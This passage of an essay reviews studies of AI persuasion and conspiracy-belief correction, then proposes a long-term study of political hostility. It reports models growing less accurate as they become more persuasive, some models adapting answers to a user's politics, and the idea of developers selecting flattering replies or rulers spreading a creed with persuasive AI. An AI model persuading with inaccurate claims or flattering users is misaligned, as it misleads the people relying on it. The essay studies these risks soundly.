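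According to PolicyEd (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views but became more likely to take part in civic life. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants still differed from the control group about a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attribute this to greater political engagement. After the weekend, participants went home to the same friends, news and parties as before, whereas a long reflection might keep people talking for years. In the second imaginary country, the organizers would also first have to persuade bitter partisans to spend a weekend together.

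### Persuasion that doesn't depend on truth

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers used AI to argue against theories that were mostly false, but AI can also argue for whatever its owner wants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. The researchers chose a position on one of 707 political issues and told the model to win the participant over to it. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most effective prompt, which asked the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

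This fits the finding that facts drive the effect on conspiracy beliefs. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People responded to what looked like evidence, and few could check dozens of claims during a short chat. Someone who gives up a false belief when an honest AI supplies evidence might also adopt a new false belief when a dishonest AI supplies claims that look like evidence.

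How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. The trend across models implied that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the listener's opinion most, which raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring arguments to what the AI knew about a person added less than one point.

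*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later study led by Hackenburg, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A ruler with such a system could try to spread his creed instead of examining it. If each of the two imaginary countries used AI to persuade its citizens of the government's outlook, the difference between the countries would grow, and R could exceed 1.

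The effects on opinions faded faster than those on conspiracy beliefs. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change in opinion remained, whereas the reduction in conspiracy beliefs had hardly faded after two months. The studies differed in country, sample and method, but a plausible reason is that one good piece of evidence can settle whether something happened, while an opinion about taxes also depends on priorities that the conversation left unchanged. If so, reflection may not change values as easily as it corrects factual beliefs.

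### AI that agrees with its user

Both sets of experiments used an AI instructed to disagree with participants. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own chatbots, and companies profit when customers come back. A developer could pick the most flattering replies with the same procedure Hackenburg used to pick the most persuasive ones.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that some models already adapt their answers to the politics of the person asking. Anna could therefore get a milder correction, or none, from an assistant with information about her politics. Their experiment measured the models' answers, but not whether anyone became more certain as a result.

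Invented numbers show how much the choice of adviser could matter. Suppose that an AI that challenges its user lowers a false belief by 15 points, while one that flatters raises it by 5. If a share q of believers choose the challenging one, the average fall is

15q − 5(1 − q).

If half of believers choose the AI that challenges their belief, belief falls by 5 points on average. If a quarter choose it, the average change is zero. If only a tenth do, belief rises by 3 points, even though the challenging AI is equally effective in all three cases. New Atlas reports that the researchers who tested conversations about recent events also think the main difficulty is getting people to engage willingly with the chatbot.

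### What people say about changing their minds

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites surveys in which many people say they would put religion above science, which suggests that they might also prefer the flattering adviser. But these surveys measure general loyalty, and people may behave differently when shown evidence about a specific claim.

In the first 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who said they gave little weight to evidence still responded to it, though less than others. About 12 days after participants talked with the AI, the researchers asked whether they agreed with statements such as that beliefs matter more than the evidence against them. The conversation had lowered belief by about 12 points among people one standard deviation less open-minded than average, and by about 20 points among those one standard deviation more open-minded.

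This result is harder to interpret because participants described their openness after the conversation, and those who had just changed their minds might have called themselves more open. But the treated and control groups gave similar answers, which makes that explanation less likely. The participants had also already gone through an argument with an AI, and a survey answer may better predict who would refuse such a conversation than what would happen during one.

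### From factual beliefs to fixed values

The conspiracy experiments are good evidence that people like Anna exist and that AI can persuade some of them. They are much weaker evidence about Clara, who wants her opponents punished whatever they have done, because her wish is a terminal value and the experiments measured belief in a claim. Political opinions, dislike of the other party and attitudes towards Jews are closer to terminal values, but each can change for practical or factual reasons while a person's deepest aims stay the same. None of these results helps settle the philosophical dispute over whether an idealized Clara would keep her wish.

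The participants also volunteered for online studies, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may not represent the most committed believers. But the participants didn't know beforehand that the subject was conspiracy theories, and relatively few left once they found out, so the sample wasn't limited to people who wanted to be talked out of their beliefs. Even those who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world moved by 9.8 points relative to the control group in the second experiment, compared with 14.7 points for everyone else, though chance could explain the difference.

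Fanatics may differ from such people in kind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes movements that placed absolute faith in an authority. The Nazi leader Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and a Khmer Rouge slogan claimed that the organization could not make mistakes. An AI that rebuts evidence point by point does little to persuade someone who believes a claim because the leader made it. It would have to undermine his trust in the leader, and he might take the attempt as proof that the AI was on the enemy's side. Still, according to the essay, many fanatics can eventually reform.

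These studies are also hard to apply to a ruler, because nobody can assign him an adviser. Participants talked for minutes with an AI that scientists had chosen, about a belief that few people around them depended on. A ruler can replace an AI that contradicts him, and he might lose his allies if he gave up his creed. He could also use a very persuasive AI on the public while consulting a compliant one himself.

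### A study that would narrow the gap

Researchers could recruit people who want their political opponents punished, in one country with bitter politics and one with calmer politics. Before any conversation, they would ask participants what they believe their opponents did, what punishment they want, and whether they would like to feel less hatred. To measure hostility through a costly action, they would also let participants give up some of their own payment to take money from a stranger who supports the other party.

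A random third of the participants would talk regularly with an AI that accurately answered their factual claims, and another third would discuss unrelated subjects. The remaining third would choose between an AI described as loyal to their side and one described as willing to challenge them. The researchers would repeat all the measurements after a month, a year and five years. People who gave up the accusation and the wish together would resemble Anna. Those who gave up the accusation but kept the wish would resemble Ben if they wanted to hate less, and Clara if they didn't.

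The sample would have to be large, because people like Clara may be rare. Suppose that 90 per cent of them would still want the punishment after a year without the AI's corrections, and 80 per cent with them. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

8 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 200

people like Clara. If one participant in ten is like her, as in the earlier invented example, each group needs 2,000 participants, or 6,000 in all three. If a third dropped out within the year, the researchers would have to start with 9,000. Hackenburg's experiments had more than eight times that number, though none of their participants had to stay for a year.

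Comparing the two countries would also give a rough estimate of R, the share of the initial difference that remains. If their average hostility scores differed by 20 points at the start and 14 points after five years of conversations, R would be 0.7. The group that chose its own adviser would give the more realistic figure. To study people more like the likely decision-makers, the researchers could recruit separate samples of legislators, senior company managers and members of extremist movements, but none of them would have absolute power or an AI that could carry out the punishment they asked for.
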